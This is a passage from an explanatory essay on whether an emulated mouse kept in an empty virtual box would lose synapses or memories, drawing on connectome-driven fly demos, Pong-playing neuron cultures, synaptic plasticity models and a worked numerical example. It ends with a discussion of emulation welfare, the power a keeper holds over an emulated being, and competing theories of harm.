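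Even so, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could test this by shuffling the connectome in the embodied fly, as Shiu and colleagues did for the feeding response. Shiu conceded that Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The same problem would affect an experiment with the emulated mouse. If trained controllers produced its movements, it could keep walking normally after losing many connections. A fault in the controllers could also make it sluggish even if all its connections were intact. An experimenter would have to inspect the wiring as well as watch what the mouse did.

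### The male fly connectome and the games

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, presents a larger map, with 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord matters for virtual flies because it contains much of the route from the brain to the muscles that Eon had to replace with commands and controllers. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, researchers can now compare the male map with an earlier one of a female brain, and they eventually hope to understand how vertebrate brains produce complex behaviour.

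Within days, hobbyists were using the map to play games. The New York Times' *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes simulated flies that solve a Rubik's Cube, dance to "YMCA" and, after hundreds of failed attempts, parallel park a car.

One demonstration used a setting much like the empty virtual box. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected the map to Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) describes his fly circling in a sealed room with glass walls and a bare stone floor. But a connectome records one animal's wiring at one time and contains no rule for changing it, so unless a programmer adds one, the fly could stay in the room indefinitely without losing a connection.

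Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, did add a form of learning to his version, which plays the shooting game Doom. The program converts each frame of the game into signals for the fly's visual neurons, and the resulting activity into moves and shots. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an injury to the character stimulates two dopamine neurons and alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections, all leading to a single output neuron of the mushroom body.

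This makes the Doom fly more plastic than Eon's, but the rule changes only the strength of existing connections, and it may not produce learning. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence that the fly survived longer with practice, and an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. He told The New York Times that the fly had killed an enemy but that he did not think it had learned to do so in order to win.

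If the changes occur only after injuries or successes, a Doom level with no enemies would leave the fly's connections unchanged. That result would follow from Wormuth's choice of rule, so it wouldn't be evidence of what boredom does to a fly. Under a different rule, such as one that weakened every unused connection a little each day, the same level could do a lot of damage.

The demonstrations made some people uneasy. One Reddit user described them as torture. A commentator in Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل*, who did not think there was a conscious fly in the computer, observed that people had sent the digital fly into battle when they could have put it in a virtual garden. According to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), someone felt so sorry for the flies that they built them a heaven of flowering meadows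 and endless fruit trees. But if a fly's wiring is fixed, the meadow would not protect it from degradation any better than the glass room would.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, explains why nobody has uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how the neurons behave electrically. Programmers have to guess these values, borrow them from other research or adjust them until the model does something interesting.

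He adds that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on one track and made little use of its vision. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself through training, so the original wiring may hardly matter.

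These are strong reasons not to call the demonstrations uploaded flies. Mineault also says they are not conscious. This is plausible but needs further argument, because a system that fails to copy a fly could still raise questions about moral status.

Mineault also notes that inherited wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, while learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. So even a complete, plastic fly emulation that did well in an empty room would be limited evidence about how an emulated mouse would do there.

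### Living neurons that play Pong

Cultured neurons avoid the problem of choosing a plasticity rule, because they grow and change by themselves. Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). They connected the chip to a very sparse virtual world, a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

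Some electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that indicated where the ball was. The program moved the paddle up or down according to the neurons' activity in other parts of the dish. The neurons received a brief, predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable, which in this game meant hitting the ball.

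The cultures had longer rallies later in a 20-minute session than in its first five minutes. To test whether feedback mattered, the researchers gave some cultures silence after a miss instead of random stimulation. In another condition, the ball bounced back after a miss, so the neurons still received its position but no signal about success or failure. Only the cultures with the full feedback clearly improved.

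This resembles the difference between the rats that used an enriched cage and those that could only watch one. In both cases, information about the world was not enough unless the neurons' own activity had consequences. The resemblance is limited, because the improvement in Pong was small and took only minutes, and Kagan and colleagues measured rallies and electrical activity but did not count synapses.

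The paper's title drew most of the criticism. Fuat Balcı and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Their objection concerns how to describe the cultures, so the difference between the feedback conditions could be real even if they are right.

In later work from the same research programme, Forough Habibollahi and colleagues (2023) found that the cultures' activity was closer to a "critical" state while they played than at rest. In that state, activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads out of control. Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues later reported that the connections between neurons reorganised during play, but they inferred those connections from which neurons were active together, which can change within minutes without any synapse appearing or disappearing.

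None of these experiments tests enrichment. To test it properly, researchers would keep some cultures in a varied game and others in a monotonous one for weeks, give both the same total amount of stimulation, and then count the synapses. The cultures would also need settled networks at the start, since young neurons in a dish are still growing most of their connections.

An older experiment bears more directly on deprivation. Daniel Wagenaar, Steve Potter and colleagues noted in 2005 that dense cultures of rat neurons keep firing in bursts that sweep through the whole dish, sometimes for the rest of the cultures' lives. They suspected that the cause was a lack of the input the neurons would have received from other parts of a brain. When they applied rapid stimulation spread across many electrodes, the bursts largely gave way to more scattered firing, like that of an awake animal's cortex.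 Deprivation may therefore distort a network's activity, apart from any loss of connections. But the stimulation didn't represent any environment, so it replaced missing input without making the neurons' surroundings more varied.

### Artificial agents in a newborn chick's chamber

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University have built virtual copies of real deprived housing. They raise newborn chicks alone in plain chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to whatever they see early in life, so the researchers can later show a chick its object from new angles beside an unfamiliar object and record which one it stays near. Most chicks recognise their object, despite having seen almost nothing else.

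In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Denizhan Pak and colleagues raised artificial agents in a copy of the chamber built in a video game engine. The agents were neural networks that learned through a built-in reward for curiosity. They came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much as the chicks did, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles.

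In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey and colleagues recorded what an agent would see as it moved around the virtual chamber and trained a different kind of network on those images, relying on the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing. The network recognised the object from new angles, which the earlier agents had struggled to do. The chamber was just as bare, so their difficulty probably came from how they learned rather than from a lack of things to see.

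This suggests that an emulated mouse's virtual world should not be judged only by how much it contains. One slowly turning object may be enough for a system to learn a general skill, if it has the right way of learning.

But the two papers measured what a new network can gain in a bare chamber, so they don't show what an emulated mouse could lose there, since it already has a lifetime of connections. Neither included an enriched chamber with companions and changing objects. Training also adjusted the strengths of connections in a network whose layout the researchers had fixed, so the agents had nothing like dendrites that could grow or retract.

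The same equipment could support a more relevant experiment. Researchers could raise an agent in a rich virtual world, copy it, and let one copy keep learning there while the other learned in the bare chamber. The second copy might well get worse, because artificial networks that keep training on narrow data often lose skills they learned earlier. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because new learning overwrites the old connection strengths. An agent could therefore become less capable in an empty world even though it still had every connection it started with.

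## What models of synapse growth predict for an emulation in a barren world

An emulated mouse kept in an empty box might forget skills without losing any connections, as an artificial network can. Whether it would also lose connections depends on how its synapses form and disappear, and neuroscientists have two main kinds of model for that. In one kind, a monotonous life leaves a neuron with fewer synapses, while in the other the number stays the same or rises. Experiments support parts of both, so for now the modeller's choice of rule would largely determine whether the mouse lost connections.

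### From experience to new synapses

In a living mouse, the unfamiliar objects and companions in a new cage make neurons fire in new patterns. Firing lets calcium into the cells, and the calcium starts chemical reactions that switch genes on or off. The cells then make growth factors and other proteins that help new spines form and survive. Dendrites may grow, and the surrounding astrocytes and blood vessels change too. If a modeller leaves out one of these steps, the model will reproduce the effect of housing only if another part of it influences synapses in the same way.

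Calcium is probably the easiest link to replace. Its level rises with each spike and falls between spikes, so it reflects how active a neuron has recently been. A neuron needs some such measure to adjust its growth to its own activity, but *Associative properties of structural plasticity based on firing rate homeostasis* (2017) describes a model that uses a running average of the firing rate instead of calcium.

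The link from activity to genes is harder to leave out. BDNF, a growth factor that neurons release when they are active, switches on an enzyme called MSK1, which helps to switch on genes. In *Experience Recruits MSK1 to Expand the Dynamic Range of Synapses*, Privitera, Morè and colleagues (2020) compared normal mice with male mice that had a mutation disabling this enzyme. They raised some of each group from birth in large cages with companions, a running wheel and changing toys. Normal mice from these cages had better spatial memory than normal mice from ordinary cages, and their synapses could both strengthen and weaken more. The mutants gained less from the same cages and lacked most of the usual changes in gene activity.

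The mutation is hard to notice in mice kept in ordinary cages. Privitera and colleagues found only three genes in the hippocampus whose activity differed between mutant and normal mice. *The Kinase Function of MSK1 Regulates BDNF Signaling to CREB* reports that the mutants had weaker signals at their synapses but learned a water maze as well as normal mice. Researchers who check an emulation against recordings from a mouse in a standard cage could therefore miss that it lacks this link. The emulation could pass most tests of learning and still respond far too little to its surroundings.

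A modeller also could not assume that a richer world always makes the same genes more active. *MEF2C and HDAC5 regulate Egr1 and Arc genes* links the genes Egr1 and Arc to the extra spines of young enriched mice. But Privitera and colleagues found less of the proteins these genes produce in the hippocampus of mice that had spent months in enriched cages. They suggest that the brain had adjusted to its new conditions.

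Some of the clearest evidence on growth factors comes from young rats. In *Insulin-Like Growth Factor 1 (IGF-1) Mediates the Effects of Enriched Environment (EE)*, Ciucci, Putignano and colleagues (2007) pumped IGF-1 into the visual cortex of rats in ordinary cages, and the rats' eyesight developed faster, as it does in enriched rats. Blocking IGF-1 in enriched rats eliminated the benefit.

Barren housing has the opposite effect. In *Early impoverished environment delays the maturation of cerebral cortex* (2018), Narducci, Baroncelli and colleagues raised rats from birth with their mothers and littermates but with little to see or do. At 12 and 18 days, these rats had fewer cells containing IGF-1 in their visual cortex than rats from standard cages. At 28 days their eyesight was 25% less sharp, but by 45 days it had caught up. An emulation of a growing mouse that left out IGF-1 would probably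 reproduce neither the delay nor the benefit of enrichment. Leaving it out might matter less when emulating an adult, because an adult's eyesight has already developed.

VEGF, another growth factor, makes blood vessels grow. Emulated neurons don't need oxygen, so an emulation could do without vessels unless the blood supply limits how many synapses a living neuron can keep, or the vessels deliver other signals that affect growth. The body's health can matter too. *Short-Term Environmental Enrichment Enhances Adult Neurogenesis, Vascular Network and Dendritic Complexity* reports that enrichment raised spine density in the hippocampus of diabetic mice, which had fewer spines than healthy mice, but did not significantly change it in healthy ones. An emulation of a healthy mouse, with no diabetes in its virtual body, would not have this shortage of spines for enrichment to repair.

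*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that adhesion molecules hold the two sides of a synapse together, and that large spines and older spines are the most likely to survive. An emulation that gave every synapse the same chance of disappearing could keep a normal number of connections and still lose old memories as fast as new ones, even in a rich world.

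Dendrites limit where synapses can form, because an axon has to pass close to a dendrite to connect with it. If the emulation's dendrites could not grow, it could add spines only to its existing dendrites. For the visual cortex of enriched rats, that restriction would reduce the estimated gain in spines per neuron from 37% to about 10%.

Astrocytes also release substances that help synapses form, while microglia, the brain's immune cells, help remove them. A modeller could include the average effect of these cells in the rates at which synapses appear and vanish. But enriched cages alter astrocytes in living animals, and constant rates would leave out that effect. An emulated mouse might then have the right number of synapses in an ordinary cage but the wrong number in an empty box.

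### Hebbian and homeostatic growth

Under Hebbian structural plasticity, synapses between neurons that are active together tend to form and last. Fauth and colleagues report that stimulation that strengthens synapses can also produce new ones within minutes, while stimulation that weakens them leads to the loss of spines. An empty box has no companions or changing objects to make groups of neurons respond together. Fewer new synapses would connect neurons with related activity, so fewer would last.

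This prediction fits the visual cortex of rats, where enriched animals have more synapses per neuron. But a purely Hebbian network is unstable, because new synapses between two neurons make them more likely to fire together, which leads to yet more synapses between them. Without some limit on synapse growth, activity could rise uncontrollably.

Homeostatic structural plasticity works the other way round. A neuron that is less active than its target grows new connections, which bring in more excitation, and a neuron that is too active removes some. Lu, Gallinaro and Rotter (2019), in *Network remodeling induced by transcranial brain stimulation*, use a simple version of this rule:

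dz/dt = ν(1 − C/ε)

Here *z* is the number of potential contacts a neuron has. These are the spines on its dendrites or the matching swellings on its axon, and each spine needs a free partner on another neuron to make a synapse. *C* is the neuron's calcium level, *ε* is the set point that it tends towards, and *ν* is the growth rate. If calcium falls to half the set point, then *C* = 0.5*ε* and

dz/dt = ν(1 − 0.5) = 0.5ν

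The result is positive, so the neuron gains contacts. Growth stops at the set point, and at 1.5 times the set point the neuron loses contacts at the same rate of 0.5*ν*. A silent neuron would gain contacts fastest.

On its own, this rule explains the housing experiments in the visual cortex poorly. If an enriched cage made neurons there more active, they should lose synapses, not gain them. If average activity were the same in both cages, the rule would predict no difference. The rule fits the large mouse study better, since synapse density in the enriched mice was about the same or slightly lower. Real brains probably combine both kinds of plasticity, with Hebbian changes determining which neurons connect and homeostatic changes limiting how active they become.

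### What happens when activity falls

Experiments that reduce neurons' activity have produced both gains and losses of spines. Fauth and colleagues cite several in which blocking activity for more than eight hours made neurons grow new spines, as the homeostatic rule predicts. Neurons that lost their input after retinal damage, eye closure or whisker trimming also gained spines in some experiments. Very high activity, as in epileptic seizures, reduced the number of spines. But many other studies found that prolonged inhibition caused spine loss.

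How strongly activity is blocked may explain some of the disagreement. In *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025) kept slices of mouse brain alive in a dish and treated them for three days with a drug that blocks a main type of excitatory receptor. They photographed the same stretches of dendrite before and after. Spine density rose at a low dose, which weakened the signals between neurons, but fell at a dose 250 times as high, which blocked those signals almost completely.

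This is good evidence that weak and strong inhibition can have opposite effects, because the researchers followed individual dendrites instead of comparing different animals. It is only indirect evidence about housing, because a brain slice receives no input from eyes or whiskers, and blocking receptors throughout the tissue with a drug is unlike keeping an animal in a dull cage.

To explain the result, Lu and colleagues simulated 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons with a different growth rule. Excitatory neurons gained contacts if they fired between 0.7 and 7.9 times a second, and lost them outside that range. The team then changed the outside input that a tenth of the excitatory neurons received. With 95% of their normal input, these neurons grew new connections and their firing recovered. With no outside input, they fell silent and lost their connections to the rest of the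 network.

If a mouse's neurons follow a rule like this, a dull box and an empty one could have opposite effects. A box with dim light, a floor and some sound might reduce activity slightly and lead to new connections, while a complete lack of input could isolate whole groups of neurons. The outcome would depend largely on whether the emulation reproduced the spontaneous firing of a living brain. A mouse model with no activity of its own, like the fly model in Eon's demonstration, would be especially at risk of such isolation.

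Silent neurons do not always recover when input returns. In the simulations, extra stimulation revived a disconnected group of neurons if they still had enough connections with each other, but the same stimulation failed if they had too few. Stronger stimulation could make the neurons too active, which also made them lose connections.

Strengthening the remaining synapses can also help silent neurons recover. When Lu and colleagues let silent neurons strengthen all their inputs, a weak form of the process had little effect, but a stronger form restarted the neurons and their synapses grew back. The recovered neurons then fired in close synchrony, which the researchers compare with epilepsy after a brain injury. An emulated mouse could therefore regain its normal number of synapses and still have abnormal brain activity.

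### Monotony without silence

An empty box may not reduce average neural activity. A living mouse in a bare cage still moves, breathes, sleeps and smells its own body, and its neurons fire throughout. In experiments that Fauth and colleagues review, firing tends to return towards its earlier level even after stronger sensory deprivation. The box could still make the activity less varied, with fewer combinations of neurons firing together, even if each neuron fired as often as before.

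Under the simple homeostatic rule, calcium would then stay at the set point and the number of contacts would not change, but the pattern of connections could still change substantially. Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter (2022), in *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks*, simulated a network with homeostatic growth and repeatedly gave extra input to one group of neurons. After eight rounds, connectivity within the group had risen from about 10% to 21%. Each neuron still had about as many inputs in total, and the network's activity between stimulations looked almost the same as before.

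The extra connections acted as a memory. In another simulation, the researchers stimulated two groups together, much as Pavlov paired a bell with food. Afterwards, stimulating one group alone produced the other's response. Such groups formed quickly but faded slowly during ordinary, unpatterned input.

This suggests that in a monotonous world, the emulated mouse might keep all 10,000 or so connections on each neuron while the groups that store its memories gradually broke up. A synapse count would miss this decline. Replay could slow it. Fauth and colleagues cite evidence that brains repeat earlier patterns of activity during sleep, which may help keep the synapses involved. An emulation that slept and replayed past activity might therefore keep its memories longer in an empty box than one that never slept.

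### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how a decline could unfold. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses. Each day it loses 2% of them, or 200, and forms 200 new ones, so the total stays the same.

Now suppose that a barren world reduces formation to 160 synapses a day but leaves the rate of loss unchanged. The number will fall until 2% of it equals 160, which happens at 160/0.02 = 8,000. After *t* days, the neuron has

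N(t) = 8,000 + 2,000 × 0.98ᵗ

After 30 days the number of synapses falls to about 9,100, a drop of 9%. The decline slows as the number approaches 8,000, and half of the eventual loss occurs in about the first 34 days. If the mouse then moves to a rich world and formation returns to 200 a day, the number rises again at a similar pace.

| Day | Rich world throughout | Barren world throughout | Barren for 30 days, then rich | Original synapses left in each case |
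|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 9,090 | 9,090 | 5,450 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 8,600 | 9,500 | 2,980 |
| 120 | 10,000 | 8,180 | 9,850 | 890 |

The last column shows that the neurons in the barren and rich worlds both lose about 4,550 of their original synapses in the first 30 days, but the one in the barren world has fewer new ones to replace them. Recovery restores the number of synapses but not the particular ones the mouse had on the first day. Only restarting the mouse from a saved copy would bring those back.

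The 2% rate is plausible. *Stress induces microglia-associated synaptic circuit alterations in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex* reports that young mice lost 10.7% of the observed spines in a week, or about 1.6% a day. They gained only 5.5%, whereas the example assumes that gains equal losses. Stressed mice lost 14.2%, but stress did not significantly change how many new spines formed.

If an empty box were stressful, it might therefore speed up synapse loss instead of slowing synapse formation. A neuron that lost 2.5% of its synapses a day while still forming 200 would also end up with 8,000. But after 30 days it would have only about 4,680 of its original synapses, compared with 5,450 in the example. So two neurons with nearly the same number of synapses can have lost quite different amounts of what the animal had learned.

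The example leaves out two things. Real synapses do not all have the same chance of disappearing, so large, old ones would probably last much longer than the table suggests. Homeostatic growth would also limit the loss of synapses. If the neuron formed one extra synapse a day for every 100 it was missing, its synapse count would level off at about 8,700 instead of 8,000.

### Running faster than real time

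An emulated mouse running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through the 30 days of this decline in about 43 minutes. If it spent that time in an empty box, it could end up with 9% fewer synapses. Recovery would be just as fast in real time, provided that the better world ran at the same speed.

If a keeper changed the virtual toys once every real day, the emulated mouse would have the same toys for 1,000 days of its own time, or almost three years. To match the daily changes in the Berkeley cages, the program would have to bring in new objects every 86 seconds. Human visitors would be no better as company, because they would seem almost motionless to the mouse.

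Speeding up synapse growth without also speeding up the neurons' firing can change the result. Modellers often do this to save computing time. In *Associative properties of structural plasticity based on firing rate homeostasis*, a neuron firing at half its target of 8 spikes a second gains two potential contacts every second, or 172,800 a day, whereas the neuron in the worked example forms 200 synapses a day. Similarly, Lu, Gallinaro and Rotter grew all the connections among their excitatory neurons in 750 seconds of simulated time.

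*Homeostatic structural plasticity increases the efficiency of small-world networks* explains that growth should be slow enough not to interfere with electrical activity but fast enough to keep the simulation short. This compromise is reasonable if researchers only want to know what kind of network eventually forms, but risky if they want to know how long a mouse can safely stay in a box. In the 2025 simulations, silent neurons with growth ten times as fast lost more of their connections before stimulation began, and stimulation that revived the slower network failed to revive them.

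### Design choices

The builders of an emulation can also choose how much of its wiring can change. The table applies four designs to the worked example, assuming that the barren world reduces only synapse formation and does so through growth factors.

| Design | After 30 days in the barren world | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wiring and strengths | 10,000 synapses, none changed | Brief adaptation only |
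| Fixed wiring, changing strengths | 10,000 synapses, but skills may fade | Lasting, within the existing wiring |
| Full structural plasticity | About 9,100 synapses | Lasting, with new connections |
| Structural plasticity, constant growth factors | 10,000 synapses, about 4,550 of them new | Lasting, but with less benefit from a rich world |

Holding everything fixed prevents the decline completely, but the mouse could not form a lasting memory of anything that happened after the scan. It might still adapt briefly. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe point out in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) that a language model with fixed connections can perform a new task from examples in its input, because the examples affect its activity. A frozen mouse might likewise notice that food had moved and go to the new place, but it would forget the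 change once the resulting brain activity died away.

Letting only the strengths of synapses change is much easier to program. Most simulators are built to keep the list of connections fixed while they run, and Fauth and colleagues note that adding and removing synapses during a simulation takes a lot of computing power. But growing new synapses lets a network connect neurons that had no link before, which in simple models greatly increases how many memories a sparse network can store. This difference appears only over time, because at any one moment a synapse with a strength of zero has the same effect as no synapse.

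An emulated mouse whose synapse strengths change could also decline in ways that a count of connections would miss. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a problem in artificial networks besides catastrophic forgetting. After long training on one task after another, many units become stuck and stop contributing, so the network learns less easily. Resetting a small share of the least useful units helps. Constant turnover of synapses might have a similar benefit in brains, though these experiments on artificial networks do not show that it does.

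Full structural plasticity is the most faithful design and the only one of the four in which the number of synapses falls. It also lets the emulated mouse recover and benefit from a better world. The other designs would be unsuitable for finding out how a real mouse responds to isolation.

Holding growth factors constant is an attractive compromise with some precedent in animals. Ciucci's team infused IGF-1 into rats in ordinary cages, which made the growth of the visual cortex depend less on the animals' surroundings. A modeller could similarly keep virtual BDNF and IGF-1 at the levels typical of an enriched mouse, so that the barren world would no longer reduce synapse formation.

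But a normal number of synapses does not guarantee a normal brain. In the example, 4,550 of the neuron's 10,000 synapses would have formed during the month in the box, when the mouse had almost nothing to learn, so they might connect neurons more or less at random. The mouse would also lose some of its ability to benefit from better surroundings, because its growth factors could not rise any further. That loss is a concern because the mice without working MSK1 learned well in ordinary cages but gained less from enriched ones. Constant growth factors could protect a mouse that has to spend a short time in a dull world, but keeping them constant permanently would make it less like a mouse.

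### Testing the prediction

Running an emulated mouse in an empty box would only show the consequences of the rule its programmer chose, as with the fly that plays Doom, so the rule has to come from living animals first.

Researchers could raise mice in enriched cages and then move half of them to bare cages, where each would live alone. For a month, they would image the same dendrites in the visual cortex every day or two and count the spines that appeared and disappeared. They would also record how often the neurons fired. This would show whether the bare cage reduces spine formation, increases spine loss or does neither, and whether average firing falls.

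The experiment would not have to be very large. If researchers followed 500 spines in each mouse for a week, and the true rates were those in the worked example, they would expect about 70 new spines in a mouse from the enriched cage and 56 in a mouse from the bare one. With only one mouse from each cage, chance could easily hide that difference. With ten mice in each group, the expected totals would be 700 and 560, a gap about four times its standard error. Differences between mice would make the real test less precise, so it might need more animals.

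The researchers should then fit each growth rule to some of the mice and use it to predict the results for the others. A harder test would be to fit the rules only to mice that stayed in enriched or standard cages, then predict what happened to those moved to bare ones. A rule that passed would deserve much more confidence than one adjusted to match all the data.

It would make sense to use the emulation only after that. An experimenter could start from one saved copy and run a dozen copies in each of three worlds: a rich one, a monotonous one with enough unvarying stimulation to match the rich world's average firing, and an empty one with no outside stimulation. Comparing the rich and monotonous worlds would show whether variety matters apart from the amount of activity. A Hebbian rule should produce fewer synapses in the monotonous world, while the simple homeostatic rule should produce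 about the same number but connect them differently. If firing fell in the empty world, the simple homeostatic rule should add synapses, while the rule from the 2025 simulations should remove them from any neurons that fell almost silent.

After 30 simulated days, half the copies from each of the poorer worlds would move to the rich one. The experimenter would compare every copy's synapses with the saved original, and test how well it remembered mazes from before the experiment and how quickly it learned new ones. If the copies regained their synapses and learned new mazes normally but had forgotten the old ones, the barren world would have made them lose memories without permanently reducing their ability to learn.

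## Whether a degraded emulation has been harmed

A month in an empty box could harm an emulated mouse only if the mouse has welfare, meaning its life can go well or badly for the mouse itself. If it does, the month could harm it by feeling bad or by leaving it with a degraded brain. Misery is a harm on every leading theory of welfare, whatever happens to the brain. Whether the decline is also a harm is less certain, because that depends on what the mouse can no longer do or enjoy and on which other life we compare with the one it had.

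### Whether there is anyone to harm

Something has moral status if it matters in its own right. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes some debate over whether sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, is all that counts. Sentience is the most plausible reason to care about a mouse. A spreadsheet that loses half its entries is a worse spreadsheet, but it hasn't been harmed, and most people would say the same of a degraded emulation that felt nothing.

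Nobody knows how to test whether software feels anything, so Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Under this principle, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, as MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes him. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail shows the same cruel impulse. He calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, so he is not claiming that the emulated mouse feels the pinch.

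In a 2013 talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg argued that scientists should give virtual animals a high quality of life, as well as virtual painkillers where necessary. The article adds that virtual environments might turn out to be too boring and need improvement. The empty box has this problem, which painkillers would not solve.

The principle has a weakness as a guide to housing, because people often treat living mice poorly. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. By the same reasoning, a cage that people consider good enough for a living mouse would be good enough for an emulated one. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes fairly strict rules in Britain, where every experiment on living vertebrates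 must be licensed and its harms weighed against its benefits. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act does not cover the rats and mice that laboratories use most. If ordinary cages make rodents ill, housing an emulation in an exact equivalent would carry that harm over to it. It makes more sense to apply the principle to what the animal can feel than to how people currently keep it.

MercatorNet's editor, Michael Cook, thinks the principle leads to an absurd conclusion. He argues that if concern for suffering leads to enforceable rights for software, people should ask whether they have misunderstood animal rights. But the principle concerns software that might suffer, and if some software did, the strangeness of the conclusion would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering.

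A more serious objection is that software could never feel anything, however closely it copied a brain. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on neurons' hardware, including how they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a model of whole neurons would be too coarse, and an emulation might have to copy much smaller parts. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues instead that feelings arise as a brain regulates a living body that has to keep itself alive. An emulated mouse would have a virtual body, but it could not starve unless a programmer made starvation possible. Even then, critics could say that the mouse only simulated having something to lose.

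The philosopher David Chalmers argued the other side. Suppose surgeons replaced an animal's neurons one by one with artificial parts that sent exactly the same signals. Its behaviour would never change, so if its feelings faded during the replacement, neither the animal nor anyone else could notice. Chalmers finds that implausible. His argument makes it harder to maintain that feelings require living cells, but it assumes that artificial parts could do everything relevant that neurons do, which Mandelbaum and Seth doubt.

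A keeper can act sensibly without settling this. If *p* is the probability that the mouse can feel, *h* the misery that a better world would prevent if it can, and *c* the cost of providing that world, the improvement is worthwhile when

p × h > c

Simulating a simple maze takes very little computation, so even a small probability that the emulation is harmed without one would justify adding it. Company is harder to justify, because if the companions are emulated mice too, a group of twelve has twelve possible sufferers instead of one. Simple scripted companions would avoid that risk, but they might not be an adequate substitute for other mice.

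### Dependence on a keeper

Even a well-meaning keeper would have unusual power over an emulated mouse. Chomanski, adapting a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, considers one being vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. The emulated mouse is vulnerable to its keeper in this way because it needs companions and things to do. It would be less vulnerable if several independent people could supply them, or if rules limited the keeper's freedom to refuse.

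A living mouse in a cage depends on its keeper too, but the keeper cannot rewrite its memories or restore it to an earlier state. Chomanski quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say the manager of a simulated world has "godlike powers" over its inhabitants and think the manager also has a god's obligations.

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether anyone may create such a dependent being. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man named Balthasar. The child will carry a device that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. A parallel story about stray kittens and puppies gives the same results for animals. So it matters a great deal how people are likely to use the power, which in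 the real world depends on institutions.

For humanlike emulations, Chomanski favours competition between protection agencies, which the emulations could pay from their own earnings and leave if the protection was poor. This assumes that whoever controls an emulation's hardware would let it leave, which is the protection it needs in the first place. An emulated mouse could not sign a contract, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages.

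A lawsuit over keeping an emulated mouse in an empty box would be difficult to decide. Chomanski points out that people can fail the vulnerable through ignorance as well as selfishness. The mouse's decline would be easy to miss, since its memories might deteriorate even if it kept a normal number of synapses. The court would also have to decide what the mouse had lost and what to compare its condition with.

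### Misery and decline

The complaint about misery can apply without the complaint about decline, and vice versa. A mouse whose wiring cannot change might be miserable for 30 days and leave the box with every synapse it had. Another might doze contentedly through the month and come out less able to learn. The misery ends when the mouse leaves the box, but the decline may last for the rest of its life.

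The decline and the misery also have different remedies. Freezing the wiring addresses only the decline. A virtual sedative might relieve the misery but speed up the decline, because a drowsy mouse would be even less active.

Decline sometimes causes misery. io9 quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines would probably have many deficits and would experience them. An emulated mouse that had forgotten its way to the nest might well be frightened or frustrated each time it got lost. The philosophical dispute, however, is about whether a lesser brain is bad for a mouse that never feels any worse for having it.

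### Three theories of welfare

According to the experience theory, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. A lesser brain then matters only through its effect on later experience, but that effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy mouse in a rich world gains 2 units of welfare a day, while a mouse in the empty box loses 1. A month in the box instead of the rich world lowers the mouse's total welfare by 3 × 30 = 90 units. If the mouse then moves to the rich world but gains only 1.8 units a day for its remaining 600 days, it loses another 0.2 × 600 = 120 units because of its decline, more than it lost from the month itself. If the mouse recovers steadily over 60 days instead, the shortfall averages 0.1 units a day over that time, for a total of only 6 units.

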